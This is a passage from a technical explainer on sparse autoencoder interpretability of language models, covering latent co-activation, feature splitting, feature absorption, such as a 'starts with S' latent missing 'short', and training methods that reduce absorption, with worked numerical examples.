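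The paper compared this with four other measures on nine latents from Llama 3.1 8B, three each for colours, days of the week and temperature. A good measure should give high values within each group and low values between groups. The Ising couplings and the conditional probabilities separated the groups most clearly, while decoder cosine and Pearson correlation did not recover them.

The test was small, with only nine latents, and the groups were about quite different subjects. The Ising model also discounts an association only if it runs through a third latent. If texts mention knives and forks together and no other latent captures why, the coupling between the knife and fork latents will remain positive and look like structural co-activation.

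Levinson thought that much co-activation comes from latents that blend several concepts, and tried to reduce it during training. A second, much smaller SAE learned to rebuild the main SAE's decoder directions from a few shared parts, and training penalized the main SAE when its directions were easy to rebuild. At the best setting, the average size of phi fell by 7.5%. A language model also did slightly better at using the latents' descriptions to tell real examples from altered ones, although the score improved for only 51.6% of matched latents. At the strongest penalty, co-activation rose. Levinson suggests that this setting pushed directions apart even where their similarity reflected something real in the data.

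### One concept that fires in separate places

Two units can also belong to one concept without ever firing together. Suppose an SAE replaces a single coffee latent, active on 500 of our 10,000 tokens, with one latent for coffee in English text and another for coffee in German. They fire on 300 and 200 tokens and share none. The conditional probabilities and Jaccard similarity are zero, and NPMI is −1, its lowest possible value. Phi is −0.025, barely different from the value of 0 expected for unrelated units, because units with these firing rates would share only 6 tokens by chance. A search for high co-activation would miss this pair. The same problem arises for latents that each cover a different part of a continuous range, such as temperature.

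Real coffee latents are less tidy. The five in layer 18 that *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* examines have these labels:

- "mentions of coffee and related terms"
- "references to coffee and coffee-related experiences"
- "references to cafés and coffee culture"
- "references to coffee and its cultural significance"
- "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee"

The researchers expected that, if the labels were accurate, each latent would fire more strongly than the others on words suited to its label. To test this, they chose ten terms for each label, such as "WiFi" and "Urban roast bar" for café culture, and measured how strongly all five latents fired on each list.

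That happened for only two of the five, the general coffee latent and the café latent. The latent labeled for coffee's cultural significance scored 1.09 on terms for that topic, while the general latent scored 4.16 and the café latent 3.35. The researchers concluded that the labels could not be used to tell the latents apart, and suggested that the SAE might have split a single coffee cluster into the five latents.

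But the labels may be at fault. The "wine and coffee" latent was weak on most of the lists because, as a further test showed, it fires mainly on words that follow "cup of" or "drank", including "poison", and does not fire on the word "coffee" alone. The general coffee latent fires on "coffee" in any context, even in the middle of nonsense. So at least these two latents respond to different things, but lists of isolated terms could not reveal the difference because it depends on the preceding words.

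Even latents with identical labels can represent different concepts. Across the model's 32 layers, more than 150 latents have labels that mention coffee, and three of them have the same label, "references to coffee". Those three fired differently on the same passage. One of them, in layer 29, responds to the letters "coff", including in "coffin".

Groups of latents can be informative even when each member makes sense by itself. In *Compositionality and Ambiguity* (December 2024), Matthew Clarke, Hardik Bhatnagar and Joseph Bloom asked how many latents researchers would understand better in groups than one at a time. They found clusters of latents that tend to fire together in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. One cluster tracked a token's position within a web address, and others covered subjects such as the days of the week.

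It is less clear how much the groups add. In the abstract for a talk two months earlier, *Features that Fire Together Wire Together* (2024), Clarke wrote that only some of these clusters could be interpreted by looking at their latents separately. His project summary, *SAE Latent Co-occurrence*, however, describes single latents as still largely interpretable on their own.

The clusters also became smaller and rarer in larger SAEs, though latents still co-occurred more often than chance. Clarke thought feature splitting was the likely reason. Two latents that fire together in a small SAE may therefore have no counterparts that do so in a larger SAE of the same network.

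## When a finer analysis splits a feature, was it one concept or several?

*Towards Monosemanticity* first described feature splitting, in which one latent divides into several as SAEs get larger. Anthropic's researchers trained SAEs of several sizes on one layer of a small language model. The SAE with 512 latents had one for base64, a format that writes binary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The SAE with 4,096 latents had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

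Of the three, one fired mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. These two promoted nearly the same next tokens, but the digit latent promoted digits much less. The researchers attributed this to the tokenizer, which joins neighbouring digits into a single token, so another digit rarely follows. The third latent had no obvious rule until they noticed that it responded strongly to "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. It turned out to fire on base64 that encodes ordinary text. Together, the three latents seemed to cover the tokens the original latent had fired on.

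Anthropic conjectured that an SAE with unlimited latents would return an ideal set of "true features". Some of these features would form clusters with very similar directions, and a smaller SAE would cover each cluster with one broader latent. On this view, the single base64 latent summarized several concepts.

Splitting also occurs in much larger models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. A San Francisco latent in the smallest SAE split into two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The two larger SAEs also had a group of earthquake latents with no nearby counterpart in the smallest. Larger SAEs therefore add new subjects as well as dividing old ones, and researchers need a way to tell which has happened.

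### Testing a split on first letters

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied feature splitting using a concept that is easy to check, the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that listed words with their first letters and ended with a new word, such as "dog", for the model to complete with "D". They then trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at the new word.

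To find out how many latents carried the same information, they used *k*-sparse probing, which limits a probe to *k* latents. They first trained a probe on all the latents with a penalty that pushed most of its weights towards zero. They kept the *k* latents with the largest weights and trained a new probe on those alone. The score was F1, which combines precision (the share of the probe's detections that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases that it detects):

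$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If letting the probe use one more latent raised its F1 by more than 0.03, they counted the concept as split across the larger set of latents. They chose 0.03 after looking at examples in which a visible split raised F1 by 0.05 to 0.1. In one example, from an SAE with about 16,000 latents, one latent fired on tokens beginning with a lower-case "l" and another on tokens beginning with a capital "L". The probe did much better with both than with either alone. For the letter N, a second latent made little difference.

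Suppose 1,000 tokens begin with L, 700 of them lower-case, and one latent fires on exactly the lower-case tokens while another fires on exactly the capitalised ones. The lower-case latent alone has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.7, so its F1 is 0.82. Adding the other latent raises F1 to 1, which easily passes the test. But if only 50 of the tokens were capitalised, the lower-case latent alone would score 0.974. The second latent could then add only 0.026, so the test would miss the split even though both latents worked perfectly.

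The test also depends on which concept the researcher starts with. Someone who trained a probe for "starts with a capital L" would find one latent and no split. The test can show only that several latents together cover a concept the researcher has already chosen, and even this is harder if more specific latents have absorbed some of its cases. Chanin and colleagues think either one "L" latent or two could be more useful, depending on the context, and they don't regard a split like this one as an error.

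### Moving latents between SAEs

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether the extra latents in a larger SAE contain anything new. They copied latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one, a method they call stitching, and measured the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, they call the latent novel, because it adds information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, they call it a reconstruction latent, because the smaller SAE already had that information and the stitched version now includes it twice.

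Suppose the activation for "dogs jump" is (4, 3) and the smaller SAE has only a "dogs" latent with the direction (1, 0). Its reconstruction is (4, 0), with a squared error of 9. Adding a "jump" latent that fires at 3 in the direction (0, 1) removes the error, so that latent is novel. Adding instead a dog-breed latent that fires at 4 in the direction (1, 0) changes the reconstruction to (8, 0) and raises the error to 25. The breed latent would be useful here only as a replacement for the "dogs" latent.

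Leask and colleagues applied this to eight SAEs for GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and to two SAEs for a larger model, Gemma 2 2B. Testing every combination of latents would have taken too long, so they used decoder cosine as a shortcut. For each latent in the larger SAE, they found the latent in the smaller one with the most similar direction, then compared the cosine between them with how adding the larger SAE's latent changed the error. In GPT-2, latents with a cosine below 0.7 tended to reduce the error and more similar ones tended to increase it, so they set the cut-off between novel and reconstruction latents at 0.7. The same comparison gave a cut-off of 0.4 in Gemma. A latent whose closest match had a cosine of 0.5 would therefore count as novel in GPT-2 but as a reconstruction latent in Gemma, so neither cut-off is a general standard for when two latents are the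 same.

Of the 1,536 latents in the larger GPT-2 SAE, 657 had no close match in the SAE half its size. One of them fired on "make sure", and its cosine with the nearest latents in the smaller SAE was only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's error was 3.29 on text where this latent fired and 2.70 elsewhere. The larger SAE's error also rose on such text, but by half as much. Adding every latent whose closest match had a cosine of 0.7 or less reduced the smaller SAE's error by almost 10%.

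For reconstruction latents, they linked every pair with a cosine similarity above the cut-off and swapped each connected group as a whole. In the simplest case, two latents from the larger SAE replaced one from the smaller SAE, as we would expect from feature splitting. But some latents in the larger SAE were linked to several in the smaller one. These looked more like combinations of existing latents than finer versions of a single latent.

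### Finer categories and combinations

Leask and colleagues explain such combinations with the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can describe every coloured shape with six latents, two of which fire at a time, such as "blue" and "square". A larger SAE can have nine latents, one for each combination, so that a blue square only needs the "blue square" latent to fire. The larger SAE contains no new information, but its sparsity penalty is lower, as it was with a single latent for "dogs jump".

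A researcher who looked only at "blue" would see one latent replaced by three narrower ones, "blue circle", "blue square" and "blue triangle". This looks exactly like feature splitting, but it gives no reason to think that "blue" was three concepts. The difference becomes visible when the researcher also looks at "square", which has split into three latents too, including the same "blue square". Anthropic had already noticed that its latents did not form a simple tree, since latents at one size could both split and merge at the next.

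*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) examines mathematically when the best solution keeps features separate. It finds that independent, rarely active features are stable and, more generally, that features tend to stay separate if turning one off doesn't change the range of values the others can take. A general concept and one of its cases, such as "dog" and "golden retriever", don't meet this condition.

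If a latent is a combination, we should be able to take it apart. Leask and colleagues tried this with a meta-SAE, a second SAE trained on the first one's decoder directions, as in Levinson's method. They trained it to rebuild each of a GPT-2 SAE's 49,152 decoder directions from 2,304 "meta-latents", using an average of about four per direction.

A latent for Albert Einstein split into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, Germany, electricity, and words that start with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system split into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. As a check, Leask and colleagues gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the original latent's description from five options. The model chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% expected from guessing. The meta-latents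 also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When they replaced the meta-latents' directions with the closest ones from such an SAE, the reconstruction became only slightly worse.

This is good evidence that many latents in large SAEs share parts with one another, but weaker evidence that "Einstein" is nothing more than those parts. Across all latents, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and the rest could include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. A meta-SAE also has to use few meta-latents at a time, which favours meta-latents that combine several concepts, just as sparsity does in the original SAE. Training another SAE on the meta-latents' directions might divide those as well.

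### Is there a canonical set of units?

If Anthropic's "true features" exist, a network has a fixed number of concepts. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique (there is no alternative set), complete (it includes every feature the network needs) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). They conclude that training larger SAEs probably won't produce such a set, and they are unsure whether one exists.

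Their stitching results show that the smaller SAEs are incomplete, but not whether a sufficiently large SAE would be complete. Even the largest ones so far seem to fall short. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their 34-million-latent SAE. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that whether a concept has its own latent depends on how often it occurs in the training data. It estimates that finding a latent for something mentioned once in a billion tokens would take an SAE with around a billion working latents. However, an SAE can still represent a concept that has no latent of its own by combining others. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

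Some distinctions may also be impossible to capture by adding latents. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, define a concept as a set of examples and prove limits on which sets a group of latents can pick out by all firing together. Suppose the activations for golden retrievers surrounded those for every other dog. In a standard SAE, any group of latents that all fired on every retriever would also all fire on the other dogs, so further splitting could not produce a group that picked out only the retrievers.

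One way to test uniqueness is to train an SAE again from a different random seed, which changes its initial weights. Paulo and Belrose (2026) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, keeping the data and their order the same. They paired the latents of the two SAEs one to one to maximize average cosine similarity, once using encoder weights and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

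Two SAEs trained with different random seeds shared 42% of their latents when each had about 32,000 latents and was trained on Pythia 160M, a small research model, but only 30% when each had 131,000 latents and was trained on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. Across nine seeds for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no partner in any of the other eight. Many unshared latents were still easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, though its cosine similarity with the latent paired with it in the other SAE was 0.10.

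Leask and colleagues had found much more agreement between GPT-2 SAEs of the same size, with 94% of latents having a match with a decoder cosine above 0.7. The type of SAE explains at least some of the difference. They trained their SAEs with the standard sparsity penalty, whereas the 42% and 30% results come from SAEs that keep only the *k* largest latents. Paulo and Belrose confirmed on GPT-2 that SAEs trained with the standard penalty agree more across seeds. Agreement also fell with SAE size and rose with longer training.

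SAEs trained with different seeds could learn different latents even if the network has a unique set of concepts, because the network may have far more concepts than an SAE has latents. Similarly, two people who each photograph 100 birds in a large forest may end up with different lists of species. But on the simplest version of this explanation, larger SAEs should agree more, since each would cover more of the concepts, and Paulo and Belrose found the opposite. They regard the latents of an SAE as one useful way to divide up the activations. On that view, finding two latents in one SAE and one in another doesn't settle how many concepts the network has.

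### Choosing the level of detail

Leask and colleagues recommend trying SAEs of several sizes and choosing the one that best suits the task. When they used single latents to predict properties of a text, such as its language or whether a review was positive, the best size depended on the dataset. In another test, they ablated the latents most relevant to one concept and checked whether probes for other concepts still worked. Larger SAEs generally did worse, although not every increase in size worsened the result.

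This advice works when there is a task with a score. A program that corrects spelling might need a single "starts with L" latent, while one that corrects capitalisation needs two. The advice is less helpful to someone exploring a model without knowing what to look for, like the researchers who found the third base64 latent.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose a rule that doesn't require a task: choose the SAE that gives the shortest description of the activations at a given level of accuracy. Imagine sending someone a list of which latents are active on each token and how strongly. If *L* of SAE's *D* latents are active, and each strength takes *B* bits, the message needs at most about

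$$L\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

bits, because naming one latent out of *D* takes log₂ *D* bits. For a GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents, 65 active at a time and 7 bits per strength, this is about 1,405 bits per token. Sending all 768 of the network's own activations at the same precision would take 5,376. At the other extreme, an SAE could have a separate latent for every possible passage of 128 tokens. Only one would be active at a time, but the formula gives about 2,000 bits, because naming one latent out of so many is expensive. Unlike the sparsity penalty, description length therefore limits how far splitting can go.

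The rule also decides when a combination deserves its own latent. Suppose features A and B are each simply present or absent. An SAE can have one latent for each, or three latents for "A only", "B only" and "both". The three-latent version always has fewer active latents on average. But if a latent fires with probability *p*, reporting whether it fired takes an average of

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

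bits. If A and B are each present 10% of the time and are independent, two latents take 0.94 bits and three take 0.95, so it is slightly better not to split. If they occur together 8% of the time instead of 1%, two latents still take 0.94 bits but three take only 0.69, and the combination should have its own latent.

On handwritten digits, this rule led Ayonrinde and colleagues to an SAE whose latents resembled pen strokes. SAEs with more active latents broke the digits into small fragments, and very sparse ones had latents that resembled whole digits. The strokes seem the most sensible choice, since they recur across digits. But the shortest description depends on the data. If knives and forks appeared together often enough, it would have a single latent for the pair, although they are plainly two concepts.

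When a feature splits into separate cases, such as capital and lower-case L, whether the rule merges them depends on how much error we allow. Reporting one general latent takes fewer bits than reporting two specific ones, so the rule merges them whenever the general latent is accurate enough.

### Features that persist as SAEs grow

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that canonical units may exist after all. They assume that a network's activations are exact sums of features, with *M* features in total and at most *K* active at once, and that the features' directions are distinct enough for the features to be recovered. They also assume that every set of *K* features occurs together, with strengths that vary freely. They prove that, under these assumptions, no other set of directions can describe the activations exactly with fewer than *K* active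 at a time, and that any set with fewer than *M* directions needs at least 2*K* active for some activations.

One illustration is a person who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". This saves a word each morning, but to describe a tree elsewhere, the person must add a second invented word, "nosidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" work better once the two can appear separately.

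The coloured shapes do not meet the theorem's conditions. No shape is both red and blue, and if colours and shapes are only present or absent, "blue" and "square" always combine in the same proportion, so nine latents could describe the shapes exactly with only one active at a time. Whether the theorem applies to a real network depends on how freely the network's concepts combine.

Real SAEs have too few latents to include every feature, so Peng and colleagues also proved a result for this case. Under suitable conditions, including the right level of sparsity, an SAE should recover the most common features first, and larger SAEs should keep those while adding rarer ones. They tested this with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents on two large embedding models, which turn a text into a single list of numbers. About 70% of the features in SAEs with 4,096 latents had matches in all five larger sizes.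 SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features.

This fits Paulo and Belrose's finding that latents with partners in every seed tended to fire often, although they also found many frequent latents with no partner. But persistence is better evidence for uniqueness than for atomicity. A latent for Einstein could appear in SAEs of every size and still be a combination of other features.

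The theory also predicts that a general latent lost through splitting will return once an SAE has enough latents to represent both the general concept and its specific cases. Peng and colleagues looked for this in word prefixes, places and species. The SAEs with 65,000 or 131,000 latents best recovered every level of these hierarchies, and in some cases the general concept became harder to find as SAEs grew, and then easier. If the San Francisco latent followed this pattern, a still larger SAE of Claude 3 Sonnet would have one latent for the city and others for its parts.

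## What if one feature falls silent because another has taken over its job?

A general latent can also remain in a larger SAE but stop firing on some of the cases it seems to cover. Chanin and colleagues call this "feature absorption". In an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, they found a latent that fires on most words that begin with S, but not on "short". A second latent fires on "short" instead, and its decoder direction includes the information that the word begins with S.

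Ordinary splitting is easier to predict than one latent taking over part of another's job. A researcher might guess that a "starts with L" latent will divide into capital and lower-case versions, but would have no reason to expect a "starts with S" latent not to fire on "short".

### Why training favours the gap

Suppose a network represents "starts with S" as the direction (1, 0) and whatever is particular to the word "short" as (0, 1). The activation for "sun" is (1, 0), and the activation for "short" is (1, 1), because "short" also begins with S.

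The natural SAE has one latent for each direction, and both fire at 1 on "short". But we can make two changes that together leave the reconstruction the same. First, we change the encoder row of the S latent from (1, 0) to (1, −1). It still fires at 1 on "sun", but on "short" it now gives 1 − 1 = 0. Second, we turn the decoder direction of the "short" latent to (0.71, 0.71) and raise its encoder row to (0, 1.41). On "short" it now fires at 1.41 and adds 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) = (1, 1), which is the whole activation.

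| | Kept apart | Absorbed |
|---|---|---|
| S latent on "sun" | 1 | 1 |
| S latent on "short" | 1 | 0 |
| "Short" latent on "short" | 1 | 1.41 |
| Active latents on "short" | 2 | 1 |
| Total activity on "short" | 2 | 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

The absorbed version is therefore cheaper both under the standard sparsity penalty and under a limit of *k* active latents.

Using a single latent for "dogs jump" gives a similar saving, but that SAE needed a third latent because "dogs" and "jump" also occur separately. The word "short" never occurs without its first letter, so the SAE doesn't need a latent that adds (0, 1) alone. The existing "short" latent can represent the combination instead, so absorption requires no extra latents.

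Chanin and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let $f_1$ be the general direction and $f_2$ the specific one, at right angles and each of length 1. They define a degree of absorption $\delta$, from 0 for none to 1 for full. The general latent has encoder row $f_1 - \delta f_2$, and the specific latent has decoder direction $f_2 + \delta f_1$. Reconstruction is exact for every $\delta$. If both features are present with probability $p_{11}$, and the general one alone with probability $p_{10}$, the expected activity is

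$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10}$$

This falls as $\delta$ rises, so the sparsity penalty always favours more absorption. According to this formula, full absorption reduces the activity on "short" to 1 rather than 1.41. The difference arises because the proof lets the specific latent's decoder direction grow to a length of 1.41, and a longer direction needs less activity to add the same amount. If every decoder direction has length 1, as is usual, the expected activity is

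$$p_{11}\left(1 - \delta + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}\right) + p_{10}$$

This also falls steadily as $\delta$ rises, so the conclusion holds, but the saving is smaller. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion using directions of length 1.

### Absorption in a toy model

These proofs show that absorption lowers the loss, but not that training will produce it. To test whether it does, Chanin and colleagues built artificial activations from four features at right angles to one another in 50 dimensions. Feature 0 was present 25% of the time and the others 5% each. When all four occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered them perfectly.

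They then changed one thing. Feature 1 still occurred 5% of the time, but only when feature 0 was present. The new SAE had this pattern:

| Latent | Fires on | Adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Feature 0 without feature 1 | Feature 0 |
| 1 | Feature 1 | Feature 0 and feature 1 |
| 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 3 |
| 3 | Feature 2 | Feature 2 |

Absorption changes the general latent's encoder but not its decoder. It also changes the specific latent's decoder, though that latent still fires on the same inputs. Because the general latent's decoder direction still matches feature 0 perfectly, examining that direction alone would not reveal the gap in the latent's firing.

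Sometimes the general latent still fires, but weakly, which Chanin and colleagues call partial absorption. In their test, they let the strength of feature 0 vary. The general latent fired at 0.22 instead of 1 when both features were at full strength, at 0.12 when feature 0 was at 0.9, and not at all when feature 0 was at 0.75. The specific latent always adds the two directions in the same proportion, and here it supplied about 0.78 of feature 0, so the general latent only had to add the remainder.

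The hierarchy doesn't have to be strict either. When 5% of feature 1's occurrences were without feature 0, the general latent still fired at only 0.67 instead of 1 on inputs with both features.

### The case of "short"

The Gemma SAE whose main S latent misses "short" has about 16,000 latents and covers layer 3. That latent, number 6510, identifies words beginning with S with an F1 of 0.81. It does not activate on "short", although a linear probe on the same activations classifies the word correctly and the model can name its first letter. The gap is therefore in the SAE's description of the network.

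Latent 1085 fires on "short" and variants such as "SHORT". Its decoder direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe's direction for S, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fires about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on other S words, so the two latents add similar amounts of the S direction.

To see whether this small component mattered, Chanin and colleagues ablated each latent in turn while the model named the word's first letter. They measured the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other 25. Ablating latent 1085 reduced this difference by more than 6, while ablating any other latent changed it by less than 0.5.

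The effect might have come from another part of latent 1085's direction, such as the part that represents the word's meaning. To test this, the researchers subtracted the component along the probe's direction and ablated the rest of the latent. The effect almost disappeared, so on this prompt the model's answer depended on the part of the "short" latent that represents the letter S.

### Measuring how often it happens

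Chanin and colleagues turned this case into a measure, the absorption rate. For each letter, they used *k*-sparse probing to find the main latents, including any that had split by capitalisation or in some other recognisable way. They then collected the words on which all of these latents were silent but the linear probe was correct. They ran an approximate form of ablation on those words, and counted a word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect met two conditions:

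- its decoder direction had a cosine above 0.025 with the probe's direction
- its effect was at least 1.0 larger than that of the next latent

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{absorbed words}}{\text{words the probe classifies correctly as having the letter}}$$

If the probe correctly classified 1,000 S words and 50 of them met the conditions, the rate for S would be 5%. They chose the thresholds by looking at examples. They report that any minimum lead between 0.5 and 3.0 would work about as well as 1.0.

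They think the rate is probably an underestimate. It only counts cases where the main latents are completely silent, so it misses partial absorption. It also requires one latent to have a much larger effect than the rest, so it misses cases where several latents share the absorbed direction. Finally, it cannot detect absorption after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then the model has copied the first letter to the position where it will give its answer, so ablating latents at the original word has little effect.

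Even so, they found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds for Gemma and some of their own for two other small models. It was more common in SAEs that had more latents or used fewer at a time. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in their geometric study of SAEs.

Later tests replace ablation with a simpler calculation. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, also measures partial absorption and absorption by several latents together. As *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explains, it measures how much each latent contributes along the probe's direction. For a latent that adds the vector $\hat{a}_l$ to the reconstruction, this share is

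$$\frac{\hat{a}_l \cdot d}{a \cdot d}$$

where $a$ is the whole activation and $d$ is the probe's direction. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) counts absorption as full if the main latents are silent and another latent supplies at least 40% of the total. This works at any layer and takes less computing, but it no longer shows that the model uses the absorbed information. Rates from the two methods are not directly comparable.

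Absorption also occurs outside spelling. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs of several sizes on a small model trained on children's stories. In the SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on "she", "her", "girl" and female names. In the SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent.

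### What absorption does to a merge

Absorption can reverse the evidence from co-activation. Take the invented pair in which A fired on 500 of 10,000 tokens and B fired on 100 of those. If B fully absorbs the general concept on its tokens, A now fires on 400 tokens and B on the same 100 as before, with none in common. The probability that A is active when B is active falls from 1 to 0, and phi falls from 0.44 to

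$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 0 - 400 \times 100}{\sqrt{400 \times 9{,}600 \times 100 \times 9{,}900}} \approx -0.02$$

Only the SAE's description of the network's concepts has changed, and one concept is still a case of the other. A researcher using phi to look for related latents would have found this pair before absorption but would now dismiss it as unrelated.

Decoder cosine may not reveal the relation either. In the example with "sun" and "short", the cosine between the two latents' directions is 0.71 after absorption, just above Zhang and Wang's cut-off for redundancy. But in Gemma, latent 1085 had a cosine of only 0.12 with the S direction, so a search for similar directions could easily miss it.

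Suppose the researcher finds the pair and merges it into one latent that fires whenever A or B did. The merged latent fires on all 500 tokens and again covers every case of the general concept, whereas A alone covered only 80%. But only a fifth of those tokens are "short", so if "short" is B's concept, the merged latent can no longer identify it. It also cannot reconstruct both kinds of activation. If it adds (1, 0), it reconstructs "sun" exactly but leaves out everything particular to "short".

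It is better to count B towards both concepts. Anyone checking for words that begin with S should look for A or B, while anyone checking for "short" should look only for B. To remove the first letter but keep the word, a researcher could ablate A and subtract only the part of B's contribution that lies along the S direction. This requires knowing the concept's direction, which is easy to find for spelling but much harder for a concept such as deception, where missed cases matter more.

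### Searching for absorbed pairs without labels

The first-letter test needs labels and a probe, which most concepts in a catalogue of latents lack, so researchers have also looked for absorption through the latents' effects. If "short" has absorbed "starts with S", both latents should affect later computations that depend on the letter, but they should never fire on the same token. Ablating the "short" latent should also affect computations about the word itself, while ablating the S latent would not.

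One attempt to find absorption used two SAEs from different layers of Gemma 2 2B. It ablated latents in the earlier SAE, recorded the changes in the later one, and looked for pairs of ablated latents that had similar effects but did not fire together. The strongest links between the layers mostly joined latents with related meanings, which suggests that the measurements were sound, but the search did not reliably find absorption.

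Some of the pairs it returned seemed unrelated. Others did fire together on prompts written to test them. A third group consisted of latents for single tokens that go together, as "Barack" and "Obama" do. Such latents can have similar effects without ever firing on the same token, even though neither has absorbed the other. The similarity scores formed one group, not the two expected if absorbed pairs were distinct. Pairs that looked like absorption appeared at both ends of the range.

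The method also fails if the later SAE has absorbed the same feature in the same way. Its "short" latent will then respond only to the earlier "short" latent, and its S latent only to the earlier S latent, so the two earlier latents will appear to have nothing in common.

### Training SAEs to avoid absorption

Another approach is to change the training so that it no longer rewards absorption. The gap requires a latent's encoder and decoder to differ, so one idea is to make them share weights. This removes absorption in the four-feature toy model, but SAEs trained this way on Gemma 2 2B still mixed features.

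Bussmann and colleagues proposed the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls. They order the latents and require the first group to reconstruct the activation alone, then the first two groups together, and so on up to the full set. The loss adds up the errors at every level:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \lVert a - \hat{a}_m \rVert_2^2$$

Here $\hat{a}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. (The full loss has another term, which keeps latents from going unused.) Suppose the S latent is in the first group and the "short" latent is not. If the S latent is silent on "short", the first group reconstructs (1, 1) as (0, 0), with a squared error of 2. If the S latent fires at 1, the error is 1. The full SAE can reconstruct (1, 1) exactly in both cases, so the loss is now lower when the S latent fires.

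A Matryoshka SAE with 65,536 latents, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, had an absorption rate of 0.05 with an average of 40 active latents per token. The rate was 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE, which keeps the largest latents across a whole batch of tokens. The Matryoshka SAE used an average of one latent per first letter, compared with three for the BatchTopK SAE. It was also better at removing one concept without disturbing others. But it explained 70% of the variance in the activations instead of 72%, and took about 50% longer to train.

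Jin and colleagues, who presented their method at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, add a penalty that looks across a whole batch of tokens. For each latent $i$, they find the latent $j$ with the most similar decoder direction and add

$$\rho_{ij}^2 \left( \lVert Z_i \rVert_2 + \lVert Z_j \rVert_2 \right)$$

where $\rho_{ij}$ is the decoder cosine, or zero if that is negative, and $\lVert Z_i \rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of latent $i$'s squared activations over the batch.

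Suppose a batch has 400 other S words and 100 occurrences of "short". The standard penalty counts 500 + 100 = 600 units of activity if the latents stay apart and 400 + 141 = 541 after absorption, so it favours absorption. The term in brackets above is √500 + √100 = 32.4 if they stay apart and √400 + √200 = 34.1 after absorption, so it favours keeping them apart. The cosine strengthens this effect because it is 0.71 after absorption but zero for the original perpendicular directions, which therefore incur no penalty.

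Their proof that the bracketed term discourages absorption applies only once absorption passes a certain degree. Of the 4,555 absorbed pairs they checked in their trained SAEs, 88.1% met this condition. They also compared absorption rates at an average of 100 active latents per token. OrtSAE, another method in the comparison, penalises similar decoder directions regardless of activity.

| Training method | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
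|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 0.147 | 0.007 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 0.098 | 0.003 |
| C²R | 0.066 | 0.041 | 0.002 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.035 | 0.003 |

Jin and colleagues describe C²R as the best of the methods that preserve reconstruction. That group excludes the Matryoshka SAE, which had less absorption than C²R on two of the three models but slightly worse reconstruction. On a score where 1 means that the model's output is unchanged, the Matryoshka SAE reached 0.960 on Gemma and C²R reached 0.963. C²R produced the most distinct decoder directions, but its penalty may push apart or suppress different concepts that happen to have similar directions.

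All these rates come from the first-letter task. *Tree SAE* (2026), which builds a hierarchy into the SAE, also uses this task. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* adds a test on families of concepts. A method that works on letters may work less well on concepts with vaguer boundaries.

### When the SAE merges features by itself

Absorption gets worse in wider SAEs, but *Feature Hedging* shows that narrower ones have a different fault. If an SAE has too few latents to represent two correlated features separately, it tends to mix part of one into the latent for the other. The paper's toy model had a general feature, a specific one and a single latent. The latent pointed mostly along the general feature, but its cosine with the specific feature was about a quarter of its cosine with the general one. Mixing reduces the average reconstruction error,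 because the latent then captures a little of the specific feature whenever that feature occurs. A stronger sparsity penalty didn't help in this case, since the mixed latent fires no more often than the general feature.

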